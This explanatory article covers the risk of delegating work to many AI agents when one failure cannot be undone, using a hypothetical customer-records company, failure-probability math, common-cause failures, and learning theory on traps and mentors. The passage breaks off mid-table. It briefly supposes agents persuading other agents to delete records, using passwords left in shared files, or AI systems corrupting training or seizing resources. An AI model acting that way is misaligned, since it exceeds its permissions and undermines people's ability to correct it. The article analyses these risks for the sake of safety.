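# Delegating work to many AI agents when one failure may be impossible to undo

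## What it means to delegate to many AI agents and to fail beyond recovery

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code, changing files or sending messages, rather than only producing text. Companies have begun to split large jobs among hundreds or thousands of agents. Each added agent is another chance for something to go badly wrong, and some failures cannot be repaired. The risk of such delegation therefore depends on both how likely it is that some agent fails and whether anyone can repair the failure afterwards. Either of these can be reassuring while the other is alarming.

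Two projects that AI companies announced in September 2026 give an idea of the current scale of delegation to agents. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and had a proof in about 88 hours, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, about 950 agents spent 21 hours searching DNA data for unusual enzymes, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN story from October 2026.

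### Agents and consequential actions

A chatbot and an agent can run on the same language model. A person reads the chatbot's output and decides what to do, whereas a program carries out commands in the agent's output, such as querying a database, running code or sending an email. The program returns the result, the model uses it to write the next command, and the cycle repeats until the job ends or someone stops it. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the paper by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues on Anthropic's DNA search, describes models that write and run code, operate analysis tools and databases, and finish long tasks with little supervision.

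An agent's action is consequential if it changes something outside the agent's own working memory. Many of an agent's steps, such as reading a customer's file, don't do this. Saving a file, sending an email and moving money do, and messaging another agent also counts because the recipient may act on the message. Consequential actions need not be harmful, and most are the work the agent was set up to do.

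*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that an agent's failures differ from a chatbot's in kind as well as severity. A chatbot's mistake is a wrong statement, which a user can notice and then correct or ignore, while an agent's mistake may be a deleted record, a sent message or a payment, which no later statement can undo. This contrast is slightly overstated, because people do act on bad advice from chatbots, sometimes with permanent results. Still, a person who has to carry out the advice has a chance to catch the error first, whereas an agent's error can be caught before it takes effect only if somebody has built in a way to do so.

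### How an orchestrator splits a job

An orchestrator is the agent or program that splits a job, hands the parts to other agents and combines their results. It may also give agents follow-up tasks. *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes an example from Anthropic's search. A supervising agent sent another agent to examine a stretch of DNA next to the genes for some odd-looking enzymes, and the second agent found the repeating pattern there that became the project's main result.

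People can do part of the orchestrator's job. OpenAI's researchers passed key ideas between teams of agents, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says they used Codex, the company's coding tool, to pull together the most useful insights from each group. How much people steered the DNA search is disputed. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who says his own unpublished doctoral research describes the same system, thinks it more plausible that there was considerably more human direction, Scripps News reported. The dispute is mostly about scientific credit, but it also bears on risk, because a person steering the agents may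 notice a mistake.

Work can be divided among agents in different ways. Anthropic's agents worked in parallel on one body of data. OpenAI gave separate groups of agents different versions of its problem, so some tried to prove that a smooth flow stays smooth and others that it can break down. Anthropic says its planned collaboration with the Allen Institute, a research organisation, divides the work by speciality, with separate agents for tasks such as combining data sets and designing experiments.

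Whether agents depend on one another's output matters more for risk than how the work is divided among them. Agents work in parallel when each does its part without waiting for another's result, and in a chain when each uses the previous agent's output.

In a parallel job, a mistake tends to stay where it happened. If one of 950 agents misreads its share of the data, the other 949 reports are unaffected. In a chain, later steps build on the mistake. Anthropic, writing about agents in biology, gives the example of fetching coordinates from the wrong genome build, meaning the wrong edition of the reference map of an organism's DNA. The coordinates may then point to the wrong places, and the biological interpretation based on them can be invalid however careful the later steps are. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian add that an early irreversible action can also limit the corrections available to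 later steps, so its harm includes everything that follows from it. However, an agent later in the chain may catch an earlier agent's error.

Both 2026 projects combined the two arrangements. Anthropic's agents, working in parallel, identified more than 200,000 enzymes of the type they sought, then narrowed them to about 3,500 candidates and finally to 20, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*. One agent reported its find, and human scientists took it to the laboratory. Later stages of such a search will probably remove an uninteresting candidate that an early stage let through, but a good candidate that an agent wrongly discards won't come up again unless someone repeats the search.

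At OpenAI, nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluid flow without viscosity, and answered it. The company then moved agents from other problems and gave them the Euler result as a starting point for Navier–Stokes. If that result had been wrong, every agent that received it would have started from the same error. To check the finished proof, another model, GPT‑6 Astra, spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step.

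Neither project depended on any single action. OpenAI's agents read from a stored copy of the internet, and the company reports that it monitored and isolated them throughout. A wrong proof would have failed when checked in Lean. Any enzyme that Anthropic's agents overlooked is still in the database, where a later search could find it. The number of agents is a poor guide to danger unless we also know what they can change.

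### Which failures someone can repair

A failure is catastrophic if a single occurrence outweighs the benefit of the delegated work, so the threshold depends on how large that benefit is. If agents save a company $2 million a year, a $50,000 blunder is a nuisance, but a $30 million blunder wipes out fifteen years of savings. For a small shop that saves $5,000 a year with one agent, the $50,000 blunder is catastrophic.

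A failure is recoverable if someone can reverse its effects, or make up for them with an acceptable amount of money and effort, before they cause lasting loss. The cleanest repair is a rollback, which returns a system to a saved earlier state. For example, if an agent garbles a file, an employee can restore yesterday's copy and lose only a little time.

Often no one can restore the earlier state, but a later action, called compensation, can make up for the effect. A shop that charged a customer twice cannot undo the second charge, for example, but it can refund the money. A failure that someone can put right in this way is compensable, and it counts as recoverable as long as the compensation is adequate and affordable. It still leaves traces that a rollback would not, since the customer went a week without the money and may remember it.

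An unrecoverable failure is one that no available action can reverse or adequately make up for. An agent issues the same command to delete a file whether or not a backup exists, but the deletion is permanent only if there is no backup. Recoverability therefore depends on an action's surroundings as well as the action itself, and people determine much of it before any agent starts work.

People also have to notice a failure and repair it before the loss becomes permanent. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian observe that an agent that proceeds on a guess typically does so silently. It leaves no record of what information it lacked or what it assumed instead, so the people who might have stepped in get no chance to. This matters more with thousands of agents than with one.

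The severity of a failure is separate from its recoverability. A fault that takes a company's website down for three days may cause severe losses in sales, but the site comes back with all its data and the company can absorb the loss. An agent's disclosure of one customer's date of birth to a stranger can't be undone, even though it may do almost no harm. The two properties still affect each other, because a failure that someone repairs quickly usually does less harm. Whether a deletion is catastrophic may depend on whether a backup exists.

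A plain count of failures hides both properties. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite Kapoor and colleagues, who introduced an agent evaluation called HAL in 2025. Kapoor and colleagues observed that the graders then in use for web agents gave a zero both to an agent that declined to act and to one that leaked a user's credit card. How often an agent scored zero therefore did not show which of those failures to expect.

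### An example: 10,000 agents and a company's customer records

Suppose a company assigns 10,000 agents to maintain its customer records. Each agent takes 100 consequential actions a day, such as correcting an address, merging two entries for the same person, issuing a refund, or filing a summary of a complaint. Together, the agents take one million such actions a day.

The invented company's pace is plausible. OpenAI counted 2.7 million messages between agents during the Navier–Stokes proof. Over 10,000 agents and 88 hours, that is a little over 70 messages per agent per day. The figure is rough because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem along the way.

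Now suppose that on one day four of the agents fail.

| What the agent does | What the company can do afterwards | What remains | Kind of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writes a bad summary of a complaint | Write a new summary from the original complaint | Nothing, if nobody has relied on the bad one | Recoverable |
| Issues a refund to the wrong customer | Ask for the money back or bear the loss, and pay the right customer | Extra payments in the accounts, perhaps an annoyed customer | Recoverable, by compensation |
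| Deletes the only copy of the records | Piece together fragments from invoices and old emails | A permanent gap where most of the records were | Unrecoverable |
| Publishes customers' private data | Take the page down and warn the customers | Copies in the hands of anyone who saved them | Unrecoverable |

All four failures could come from the same kind of mistake, in which an agent confuses one entry, account or folder with another. The mistake may be equally likely each time, but the company's position an hour later differs.

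Small changes in circumstances would move some of these failures to another row. The bad summary is no longer recoverable once an employee relies on it, for instance by rejecting a claim whose deadline then passes. One wrong refund is easy to correct, but a thousand in a day could overwhelm the staff who have to trace them. With a backup that the agents couldn't reach, the deletion would disrupt work for an afternoon rather than threaten the whole business.

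The published data is a harder case. The damage depends on what the agent published. A list of postcodes might do little harm, while the medical details of every customer could ruin the company. A backup doesn't help in either case, because the company still has its data and the problem is that other people have it too. Any protection therefore has to work before the agent publishes.

The example raises three questions. How does the risk of at least one catastrophic failure grow as the company adds agents and actions, given that even a mistake that happens in one action in a million would occur here about once a day on average? Which failures can people undo or make good, and what do they need in place beforehand to do so? And what helps with an action like publishing private data, which no one can remedy afterwards?

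## Theory: how the chance of one catastrophic failure grows with the number of agents

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described how a group of mostly reliable agents can be unreliable as a whole. Christiano wanted to build one strong, slow agent out of many weak, fast ones, but found that the obvious way of combining them makes failure more likely. In Christiano's example, the combined agent has a 10% chance of turning out bad. The textbook chapter *Iterated Amplification* gives an example consistent with that figure, in which a system makes ten decisions, each with a 1% chance of going wrong, and any single failure spoils the result.

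All ten decisions go right with probability 0.99^10, or 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance of failure. More generally, suppose that each of n agents fails catastrophically with probability p. Suppose also that the failures are independent, so one agent's failing tells us nothing about whether another will fail. The chance that at least one agent fails is then

1 − (1 − p)^n

When np is small, the chance that at least one of n agents fails is close to np, where p is each agent's chance of failing. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) gives the example of three coding agents that each have a 10% chance of making an error in their part of a software change. If the errors are independent, the exact chance of at least one is 27.1%, and np gives 30%. If each agent's chance of error were only 0.1%, the exact chance would be 0.2997% and np would give 0.3%. The exact chance is never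 higher than np, even when failures aren't independent, because np counts a case twice when two agents fail in it.

Christiano also pointed out that repeatedly combining agents can drive a tiny failure rate towards 1. Suppose an orchestrator splits a job among ten agents, each of them splits its part among ten more, and so on, and each agent at the bottom has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing. With three levels there are 1,000 agents at the bottom, and the chance that at least one fails is about one in a million. With nine levels it is 63%, and with ten it is above 99.99%. A company can reach a similar number of agent runs without nine levels of delegation by running its agents every day. As a remedy, Christiano proposed having several agents vote on each decision.

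### The failure rate that a million actions a day requires

The invented company with 10,000 agents takes one million consequential actions a day. If p is now the chance that a single action fails catastrophically, and p is one in a million, the company should expect an average of one such failure a day. The failures fall unevenly, so about 37% of days have none, another 37% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more. The chance of at least one on a given day is therefore 63%.

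Counting by agent instead of by action gives the same result. Each of the 10,000 agents takes 100 actions a day, so each has about a one-in-10,000 chance of failing that day. A company with 1,000 agents that each took 1,000 actions a day would also face a 63% chance of at least one failure a day. Only the total number of actions matters, as long as p stays the same.

The company can also start from the risk it will accept and work out how low p must be. To keep the chance of any failure at or below a target T, p can be no higher than 1 − (1 − T)^(1/n), which is roughly T/n when T is small. For a 1% daily chance and a million actions, p has to be about one in 100 million per action, a hundred times lower than before. A 1% daily chance would still be a poor standard for a failure that could close the company, because it compounds to 97% over a year.

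| Chance that one action fails catastrophically | Average failures per day | Chance of at least one in a day | Chance of at least one in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% | Practically certain |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | Practically certain |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1.0% | 97% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.1% | 31% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 3.6% |
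| 1 in 100 billion | 0.00001 | 0.001% | 0.4% |

Aviation regulators have worked backward in this way since the 1960s. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how British officials set limits for Concorde and later airliners. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore allowed one severe accident per 10 million flight hours from all system faults combined. They then assumed that there were at most 100 possible kinds of catastrophic system failure and divided the allowance equally among them, so each could occur no more than once per billion flight hours.

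The company could divide its own allowance in the same way, but among 365 million actions a year rather than 100 types of failure. It would also struggle to check whether its agents met the standard. To be 95% confident that p is below one in 100 million, it would have to observe about 300 million actions in a row without a catastrophic failure. That would take about 300 days of normal operation, and the company would run the risk throughout unless it tested the agents on a copy of its systems where actions had no permanent effects.

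### When one failure ends the enterprise

Suppose the failures are repairable, happen once a day on average, and cost $500 each to fix. The company will spend about $180,000 a year on repairs, and in most years the bill will be within roughly 10% of that. It can budget for this amount and compare it with what the agents save. As the number of actions grows, the bill gets larger but more predictable in percentage terms.

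A loss that closes the company doesn't average out like this, because there are no later gains to set against it. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, call this a problem of ruin. Their standard case is a gambler who has lost everything and so cannot return to the game. An enterprise that takes one such risk in each period, with probability p of ruin each time, survives t periods with probability

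(1 − p)^t

With n risky actions in each period, the exponent becomes nt. Taleb and colleagues use the example of a one-in-10,000 risk, which looks reasonable when taken once. Someone who keeps taking it has a 50% chance of ruin after about 6,900 exposures and a 95% chance after 30,000. Each later exposure seems acceptable for the same reason as the first, so judging them one at a time never reveals the cumulative risk.

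Suppose agents save a company $2 million a year but create a 5% chance each year of a serious failure. If the company can repair each failure, it saves $40 million over 20 years and pays for about one repair on average. If a failure ends the company, its chance of lasting 20 years is 36%, and its expected savings fall to about $24 million. That figure doesn't include the lost value of the company itself. The employees and customers of any one company can't average out these losses the way an investor with small stakes in hundreds of such companies could.

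Taleb and colleagues go further and treat the harm from ruin as infinite because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit can justify any real chance of it. They confine this argument to systemic, irreversible harm, such as the end of life on the planet, and regard risking everything one has as generally a matter of individual preference. A company's bankruptcy is a large but finite loss, so it can reasonably be weighed against gains.

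The survival formula doesn't depend on the harm being infinite, so it applies to the company as well. Knowing how soon ruin becomes likely is more informative than knowing that it is certain eventually. At a one-in-a-billion chance per year, ruin becomes more likely than not after about 700 million years, which no company needs to plan for. At a one-in-100-million chance per action and a million actions a day, it takes 69 days.

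### When agents fail for the same reason

Agents that run on the same model, follow the same instructions or use the same tool may fail together. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines common-cause failures as cases where several components fail because of a shared root cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents with the same base model or tools may have correlated failures, but adds that evidence from deployed systems is still limited.

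To see the effect, take 1,000 agents that each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing. Suppose a tenth of that chance comes from one shared cause, such as a faulty instruction that makes all of them fail at once. The shared cause then strikes with probability one in 10,000, and each agent separately has about a nine-in-10,000 chance of failing by itself. No failure happens only if the shared cause stays away and every agent also avoids its own failure, so the chance of at least one failure is

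1 − (1 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.0009)^1,000 ≈ 59%

If the 1,000 agents failed independently, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%. Correlation between failures raises the chance that all 1,000 fail together from practically zero to about one in 10,000.

| Share of each agent's failure rate that comes from the common cause | Chance that at least one of 1,000 agents fails | Chance that all 1,000 fail together |
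| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63% | 1 in 10^3,000 |
| One tenth | 59% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Half | 39% | About 1 in 2,000 |
| All of it | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |

Every row has an average of one failure. A common cause groups the same failures into fewer, larger events, so more occasions have none. This assumes that each agent's p stays fixed. If a company adds a shared tool that brings its own faults, p rises, and the chance of at least one failure can rise too.

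Whether a shared cause raises or lowers the risk of irreversible harm depends on how many failures it takes to do that harm. If a single deletion can destroy the company, the first column of percentages matters most, and shared causes reduce those percentages. If the company can correct one wrong refund but not thousands in an afternoon, the danger is that many agents fail together, which shared causes make more likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction for society as a whole. Expected losses add up whether or not failures are independent, but dependence changes the probability of several severe losses at once, and disturbances that people could manage separately may do more damage when they coincide.

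The FAA counts any set of failures in an aircraft design as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent. Designers must assume that any single failure will happen, however improbable, and make sure that it would not be catastrophic. By that standard, a company with 1,000 copies of one model could not multiply small probabilities to show that the copies won't all fail. It would have to be able to survive if they did.

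Uncertainty about p also works like a common cause. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a flaw that makes one action in a million catastrophic, and that without the flaw the rate is one in 10 billion. The chance of a failure within the year is then only about 13%, because either all the agents have the flaw or none do. If we instead used the average rate, about one in 10 million, a failure would be practically certain according to the earlier table. So the formula can greatly overstate the risk over a long period when the uncertainty is mostly about the model itself. An easy precaution is to run three million trial actions on a copy of the company's systems. If the model has the flaw, this would reveal it with 95% probability, provided that the trial resembles the real work closely enough to trigger it.

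### One agent doing all the work

Comparing 10,000 agents with one agent that does a ten-thousandth of the work is misleading. If a single agent took all million actions, with the same p per action, the company would still face a 63% chance of a catastrophic failure that day. At a given p, the risk depends on the number of actions, however many agents share them. In practice, though, a company often uses many agents because one could never do all the work, so having more agents often means taking more actions and more risk.

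Splitting a job could still change p. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) analysed tests by METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. The tests used 170 tasks, mostly in software and related fields, each rated by how long it takes a person. Ord found that a constant chance of failing for each minute a task takes a person explained the results fairly well. On this model, an agent that completes a one-hour task half the time completes a two-hour task a quarter of the time. Six 10-minute tasks that must all succeed are together as risky as one 60-minute task, so dividing the work doesn't change the total risk.

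Ord withdrew this view in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, with a parameter k that is below 1 if the failure rate falls during a task and above 1 if it rises. For every model, k was below 1, with values clustered around 0.6. If agents' failure rates do fall within a task, fresh agents are at a disadvantage because each starts in the riskiest stretch. When k is 0.6 and the risk is small, six agents that each do a sixth of a job carry about twice the total risk of one agent doing all of it.

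*On Economics of ASI Agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this reasoning to conclude that dividing a long plan among agents is strictly worse than having one agent retry. But retrying only works if the failed attempt did no lasting harm. If an agent deletes the only copy of the records, a second attempt will not help.

The falling failure rate may also be an artifact of combining tasks of different difficulty. Some tasks are harder than others of the same length, and an agent's successes on long tasks will come mostly from the easy ones. The combined curve therefore flattens out, and agents seem to become safer as they work, even if the failure rate within every task is constant or rising. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of the kind METR and Hamilton fitted cannot rule out a rising rate within tasks, however much data they use.

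Repeated runs of the same task help show how much of the curve's shape comes from differences between tasks. Those differences explain more of the shape if an agent consistently succeeds on some tasks and consistently fails on others. Using this idea, Zhao found evidence against a constant or falling rate for five leading models in one release of METR's data. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The finding also rests on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, such as that a long task behaves like a short one that carries on for longer.

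Other measurements conflict. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a failure rate that accelerates over long runs, which would favour fresh agents. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of increasing length and also concludes that reliability falls faster than a constant failure rate implies. One of them, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22% of tasks four times as long, where a constant rate predicts about 33%. But the average over all ten models fell less than a constant rate predicts, from 76.3% to 50.5% rather than to roughly 34%.

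All of these studies count a task as failed if the agent doesn't complete it, whether or not the agent does any harm. They don't show whether the chance of a catastrophic action rises or falls as an agent works, so a constant p per action is reasonable only as a starting assumption.

Splitting a job also adds handoffs that a single agent wouldn't need. Banu points out that when one agent passes work to another, it usually sends a summary, which may leave out something the next step depends on. If the first agent finds that a folder holds the only copy of some records but doesn't mention it, the second may delete the folder while doing its own part correctly. This counts against splitting a job into a chain, but it matters much less for parallel work.

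### Counting only the actions that can do lasting harm

Dividing the work has a clear advantage when it lets the company divide the access too. One agent that does all the work on customer records needs permission to correct addresses, issue refunds, delete entries and publish pages, and it may hold all of these permissions at once. An agent that only corrects addresses needs only the first. If it makes a mistake, the damage is limited to addresses, which the company can restore from a backup.

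If only 10,000 of the company's million daily actions could do unrecoverable harm, and each of those still failed catastrophically one time in a million, the chance of such a failure in a day would drop from 63% to 1%. Making the agents a hundred times more reliable would reduce the chance by the same amount, but restricting their access is probably much easier.

For unrecoverable failures, then, n should be the number of chances to do irreversible harm, not the number of agents. This is the most important correction to the simple argument, because it means a company can add agents without adding much risk, provided the restrictions on them hold. An agent that can't delete records may still persuade another agent to delete them, or find a password that someone left in a shared file. Any irreversible actions that agents can take through such routes must be included in n.

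Actions also differ in how likely they are to go wrong. When the rates are small, the company can add them up. Suppose 1,000 actions a day are unfamiliar and have a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, while the other 999,000 are routine and have a one-in-a-billion chance. The unfamiliar actions account for 99% of the expected failures, so handing them to people would make the company much safer while leaving agents with 99.9% of the work.

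### Whether better models will solve the problem

Agents have improved quickly, and p may keep falling. METR found in early 2025 that the length of tasks agents could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every seven months. Ord notes that this trend would result if the failure rate per minute of work were halving every seven months. If catastrophic failures became rarer at the same pace, going from one in a million actions to one in 100 million would take just under four years.

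Catastrophic failures may not follow the trend for ordinary ones, however. METR's method is most reliable for tasks that agents complete about half the time, and extending it to rare failures is largely guesswork. In the 2026 article, Ord compares two curves that fit METR's data about equally well. Their estimates of the length of task that agents can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20. Estimating a failure rate of one in 100 million requires extrapolating much further from the data.

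Still, a falling p can change the long-run result. Ruin is certain eventually if its annual chance stays constant, but not if that chance shrinks fast enough. With a constant 10% annual chance, a company has a 12% chance of lasting 20 years. If the chance starts at 10% and halves every year, the company has an 81% chance of never being ruined in this way. The total annual risk has to shrink, and it depends on the number of dangerous actions as well as on p. Better agents will probably get more work and wider access. Even if p halves every seven months, the total annual risk rises when the number of dangerous actions grows more than about 3.3-fold a year.

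## Theory: which failures can be corrected and which cannot

People deal with most mistakes by noticing them and fixing the cause. According to Christiano, this is enough for an AI system when the situation is low-stakes, meaning that no small number of decisions matters much. All that matters is the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. Correcting addresses in a customer database is usually low-stakes, but deleting the only copy of the database isn't.

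### Retraining a system on its own mistakes

Suppose a system makes a long series of decisions while its developers keep retraining it on the results. Christiano's formal version uses three quantities:

- T is the number of decisions.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the most that any single decision can cost. It includes all the later effects of the decision and assumes that the system decides well from then on.
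- k is the delay before a lesson takes effect. The developers can train the system on everything up to decision t before it makes decision t + k.

The goal is to keep the system's total loss, compared with an aligned system (one that does what its users want), within

O(ρk√T)

The O means "at most a fixed multiple of". Suppose the multiple is 1, each decision can cost at most $10, and lessons take effect by the next decision. The system then loses at most $1,000 over 10,000 decisions, or 10 cents per decision. Over a million decisions it loses at most $10,000, or one cent per decision. The total loss keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero.

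The bound comes from a thought experiment in which an aligned system starts out making every decision and the real system takes them over one at a time, beginning with the first. Each handover lowers the value of the whole series by at most ρ, and these reductions add up to the real system's total loss. The total includes permanent damage because ρ covers all of a decision's consequences. The remaining problem is the ordinary one of learning to make better individual decisions. Mathematicians have proved that a system that keeps updating by gradient descent, the standard training method, can hold such a total to around √T.

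Their proofs assume that the loss is convex, which isn't true of neural networks. Convex means, roughly, that the loss has a single valley, so going downhill always leads to the best settings. Christiano argues that a similar bound should still hold if we compare the system with the best one that training could find, and he thinks the experiments so far are broadly consistent with this. The argument also assumes that developers can measure how good each decision was. If they can't, retraining may reinforce mistakes instead of removing them.

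Under these assumptions, nobody has to foresee every unusual case. When new kinds of input arrive, the system may perform badly for a while, but retraining corrects it and little is lost in the process.

Now suppose that one of the decisions could cost $30 million. ρ is then $30 million, and the bound for 10,000 decisions is $3 billion, which is probably far more than the company has to lose. A system could stay within the bound and still ruin the company on its first day. Retraining couldn't undo this, because it only improves later decisions and the company wouldn't be around to make any. Christiano therefore regards the bound as meaningful only when ρk is small compared with the total value at stake. Low stakes also require that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people, since people must remain able to retrain them.

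Running many agents at once raises the damage they can do before anyone corrects them. One agent that makes k decisions before a lesson takes effect can do up to ρk of damage, and n agents working at the same pace can do up to nρk. The invented company has 10,000 agents that each take 100 actions a day. If it retrains them overnight and no action can cost more than $10, one agent could lose the company at most $1,000 in a day, and all of them together could lose it up to $10 million. A loss that large is practically impossible if the agents fail independently, but not if they share a faulty instruction. The benefits of the work also grow with the number of agents, but the company's reserves may not grow with them.

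Correcting the agents more often lowers Christiano's bound. If we treat each day's work as a single decision that can cost up to $10 million, the bound for a year is about $190 million, again with a multiple of 1. If the company corrected its agents every hour, the bound would fall to about $39 million.

Christiano also warns that low stakes per decision don't guarantee safety. Even if every big change had to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, things could get steadily worse if people couldn't understand what the AI systems were doing. For example, agents that merge customer records might mistakenly combine a few pairs of different people each day. An employee could easily separate any one pair. But if nobody can tell which merges were wrong, the developers have nothing to retrain the agents on, and after two years the company may no longer be able to tell which records belong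 to which customers.

### Traps that a learner cannot discover safely

Learning theory uses the word "trap" for a failure that later learning can't make up for. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once reached, makes regret grow in proportion to time, however well the learner acts from then on. Regret is the difference between the reward the learner gets and the reward the best possible policy would have gotten.

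Kosoy gives an example with two states and two actions. In the first state, action *a* earns a reward of 1 and leaves the learner where it is. Action *b* moves it to the second state, where it earns nothing forever. In another possible world, *a* and *b* have swapped effects. If the learner doesn't know which world it is in, neither action is safe, and picking at random leaves it stuck in the second state half the time. More computing power wouldn't help, because the learner can find out which world it is in only by acting.

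Most theoretical guarantees for learning by trial and error avoid this problem by assumption. Some assume that the learner can get from any state back to any other. Others assume that it returns to the start after each attempt, as in a video game. A third approach judges the learner only by how well it acts from its current state, so a learner stuck in a trap can still get a perfect score.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) made no such assumptions. They studied learners that are guaranteed to eventually act optimally, from wherever they are, in any environment a computer could simulate. Such a learner can never be sure that it hasn't missed something better, so it has to keep trying everything. They proved that, unless the environment offers near-maximal rewards forever, the learner will with probability 1 either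 be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its own destruction. The paper calls the second outcome incapacitation because any capable agent in the real world could destroy itself.

The impossibility result covers only learners that have to take an action to find out how much harm it does. No company would deploy an agent that tries every possible command, and agents built on language models start with a lot of knowledge, including what a delete command does. That general knowledge isn't enough to determine whether a particular folder holds a company's only copy of its records, but the agent could look for a backup first, which does no harm, or ask somebody.

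The same limit applies to companies deciding which agents to trust. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) models someone who repeatedly chooses between doing a task and delegating it, and learns from the results. In preliminary simulations, a standard trial-and-error method converged on the best choice, but the paper notes that this method becomes less useful as the stakes rise. A company can learn which agents are good at correcting addresses by watching a few thousand corrections, but it can't learn this way which agent would delete its only database.

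### Learning from a mentor instead of from disaster

A learner can avoid traps if somebody who knows about them will answer its questions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how often it would need to ask. At each step the learner either acts by itself or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner never observes these probabilities. Their product is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps. The survival formula (1 − p)^t is the special case where the risk is the same at every step.

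The learner should do almost as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. Ordinary learning theory requires only that the average loss per step go to zero, which still permits 1,000 serious mistakes in a million steps. When one mistake can be fatal, the total extra risk has to go to zero.

Plaut and colleagues first show that if the fraction of steps on which a learner asks for help shrinks towards zero, then in the worst case the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a mentor who never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so the learner can't use advice about one section to work out what to do in another.

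Suppose a learner takes a million steps across 10,000 sections and asks 1,000 questions. It asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong about half the time there, making about 450,000 mistakes. If each mistake has, on average, a one-in-40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of policies simple enough to learn by ordinary methods. The algorithm runs a standard learning method, which keeps the number of mistakes low. It also asks the mentor for help whenever the current situation is too different from those in which the mentor chose the proposed action, which limits the harm from each mistake. As T grows, the algorithm's extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking for help both go to zero.

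Another assumption, called local generalisation, limits the harm a mistake can do. It holds that an action the mentor took in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. This is often reasonable, but two folders with almost identical names can differ in whether they have a backup. Plaut and colleagues point out that similarity doesn't have to mean surface resemblance, so a good description of the two folders would place them far apart. But an agent that hasn't checked for backups doesn't have that description.

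An agent that did nothing would avoid most catastrophes, so the theory also has to cover agents that do useful work. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to learners that earn rewards in a world with irreversible changes and no resets. Over time, the learner's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the learner asks for help less and less often.

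They become rarer very slowly, however. If m numbers describe each situation, the bound on questions grows roughly as T^((2m+1)/(2m+2)). Ignoring constant factors, here is what that means for a million steps:

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Bound on questions in a million steps | Share of steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | About 32,000 | 3% |
| 10 | About 530,000 | 53% |
| 100 | About 930,000 | 93% |

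These are upper limits, and Plaut and colleagues expect that giving the learner some data in advance could improve them considerably. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which nobody knows how to do. So the theorem shows that safe learning with a mentor is possible, but gives little reason to think that a company could supervise a million varied actions a day with a handful of employees.

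The guarantee also depends on how good the mentor is. If the mentor would eventually delete the database, an agent that matches the mentor eventually deletes it too. Kosoy's version instead requires an advisor who never enters a trap and always has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. An employee who is cautious but not especially skilled might meet this requirement better than an expert who sometimes takes risks. The learner acts alone only when it is confident that an action is safe, and it can end up doing better than the advisor. Kosoy proves this only for worlds with finitely many states and a finite list of hypotheses about how they work.

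### Rolling back an agent and rolling back the world

How far a software agent's action can be undone depends first on what it changed. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes the agent's memory from the world outside it. A program can always roll back the memory by deleting the latest part of the agent's context, the text the model works from, but it can roll back the world only partly.

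Rolling back an agent's memory without also reversing its actions can cause new failures. For example, an agent that has issued a refund would have no record of it after the rollback and may issue it again. If the agent has also sent messages to other agents, somebody would have to roll back their memories too.

Zhai and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a user changes the instructions halfway through a job. They sort actions into four classes according to what it would take to undo them:

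| Class | What it means | Example | If the new instructions conflict with the action |
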